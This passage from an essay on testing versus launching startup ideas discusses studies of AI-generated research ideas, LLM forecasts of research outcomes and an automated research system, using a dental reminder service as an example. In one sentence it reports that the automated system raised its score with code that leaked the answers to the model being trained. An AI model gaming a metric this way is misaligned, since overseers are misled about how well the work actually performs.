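GPT-4 is now several models out of date, and 80% of the owners had never used a generative AI tool before. Newer models may give better advice, and owners may have become better at judging it. But in 2026 Romasanta and colleagues still found models giving generic advice, recommending the same fashionable strategies. Another trial of an AI business adviser is under way in Kampala, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*. INFORMS's *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (2026)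 describes a similar finding among employees, who gained most from AI when they understood their own strengths and limits, and so knew when to rely on it.

### Research ideas before and after people carried them out

If the difference lies in choosing good advice, it matters how well people can judge an idea before anyone has tried it. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* measured this for research on language models. The researchers randomly assigned 43 experts to carry out either a human idea or one from an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experts spent an average of 103 hours each and could not change the core of the idea. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from had scored them before they were carried out, and other reviewers scored the finished projects. All scores are out of 10.

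| | AI ideas: on paper | AI ideas: finished | Human ideas: on paper | Human ideas: finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

On paper, the AI ideas scored clearly higher than the human ideas on every measure. Their scores then fell much further, and the lead disappeared. Someone who had funded the ideas with the best paper scores would have picked mostly AI ideas without getting better results.

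Within each group, the scores ideas received on paper were also a poor guide to their later scores. The correlation between the two overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. With only 24 AI projects, the true correlation for AI ideas could still be as high as 0.3, so the first scores may have had some predictive value.

The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. When they had only the proposals, they often assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Once they had results, they noticed weak performance, missing comparisons and high computing costs. Some AI ideas were also too ambitious to carry out in three months. One earned high marks for excitement because native speakers from different cultures would rate a model's answers. The expert who carried it out used an AI judge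 instead to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human ratings. Six AI ideas lost human ratings in this way, but excluding those six ideas didn't change the main result. Another AI idea relied partly on a dataset that doesn't exist, which a quick search would have revealed.

A founder can make the same mistake as the reviewers. For example, a $99-a-month service that saves dental practices from phoning patients is an exciting idea if the founder assumes that practices will pay for it.

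But research projects are an imperfect guide to products. These ideas all concerned ways of prompting language models, and the final judges were other researchers rather than customers. A product's success also depends on its price, how the company reaches customers and what competitors do. Founders can change a product when they learn something, as the founder of the reminder service did after the interviews, but the experts had to keep the original idea. The AI model was also old, and a newer one might propose more practical projects.

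Language models can also predict with some accuracy which ideas will work before anyone tests them. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system, built on a version of GPT-4.1 trained on past results, that predicts which of two research ideas will perform better. It was right 64.4% of the time for ideas about language processing, well ahead of human experts, and 63.6% of the time for unpublished ideas, some of them AI-generated. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) proposes using such predictions to shortlist ideas before running experiments, which is a sensible use for a method that is wrong about a third of the time. No similar record exists for predictions about new products, so a founder who ranks ideas this way can't know how often the ranking will be wrong.

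### The case for launching without a test

If judging ideas on paper is unreliable and testing leads founders to drop some good ones, they might do better to launch straight away. A launch also produces better evidence than a page that asks for deposits.

This argument is strongest when a launch costs less than the test. For example, serving three practices by hand for a month takes about 60 hours and brings in $297. If the founder values an hour at $25, the month has a net cost of about $1,200. The deposit page cost $3,200, so it would make little sense to run it just to decide whether to try the manual service. If the first version instead required $30,000 of programming, the page would be cheap by comparison.

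Research on training AI models shows how far this approach can go when each attempt takes few resources. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a model proposes hundreds of ideas, software runs an experiment on each, and the model sees the results before proposing more. Within ten rounds, it raised a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best student in a Stanford course. On another task, it cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, although human experts had reached 2.1 minutes. Learning from results clearly helped, since the system did much better than a model that had the same number of attempts but didn't see how its earlier ideas had performed.

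A founder can copy this only in part. Unlike a failed experiment on a computer, which harms nobody, a failed reminder service could lose a patient's message about an urgent appointment. The founder also can't try hundreds of versions on a few dozen practices. Any trial also needs a trustworthy measure of success. During development, Si and colleagues found several times that the AI had improved its score with code that let the model being trained see the words it was supposed to predict. Sign-ups at a large discount could similarly mislead a founder.

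Nearby competitors are another reason to hurry. If practices sign yearly contracts with a competitor, a founder who arrives two months later may have to wait until those contracts end. But a head start helps little if the product is wrong. In the dental example, a founder who rushed out the original reminder service would have been selling something that ten of the 12 practices already had. The interviews that revealed this took far less time than building the software.

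The four Camuffo trials provide limited evidence about whether delay from testing hurts firms. If working scientifically had seriously slowed founders down, the hypothesis group would probably have earned less, but its average revenue was higher in every trial. However, the researchers followed the firms for at most 16 months, so they could have missed sales lost to faster rivals. They also didn't assign anyone to launch without testing.

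The trials suggest that a founder who launches first should decide in advance when to stop. The clearest effect of the training was that more founders quit, and did so sooner. Quitting may be especially hard for a founder with paying customers. Before the month of answering messages by hand, the founder could write down that the service ends unless two of the three practices pay for a second month at full price. The founder should tell the practices this before they sign up, so they can keep their old system ready.
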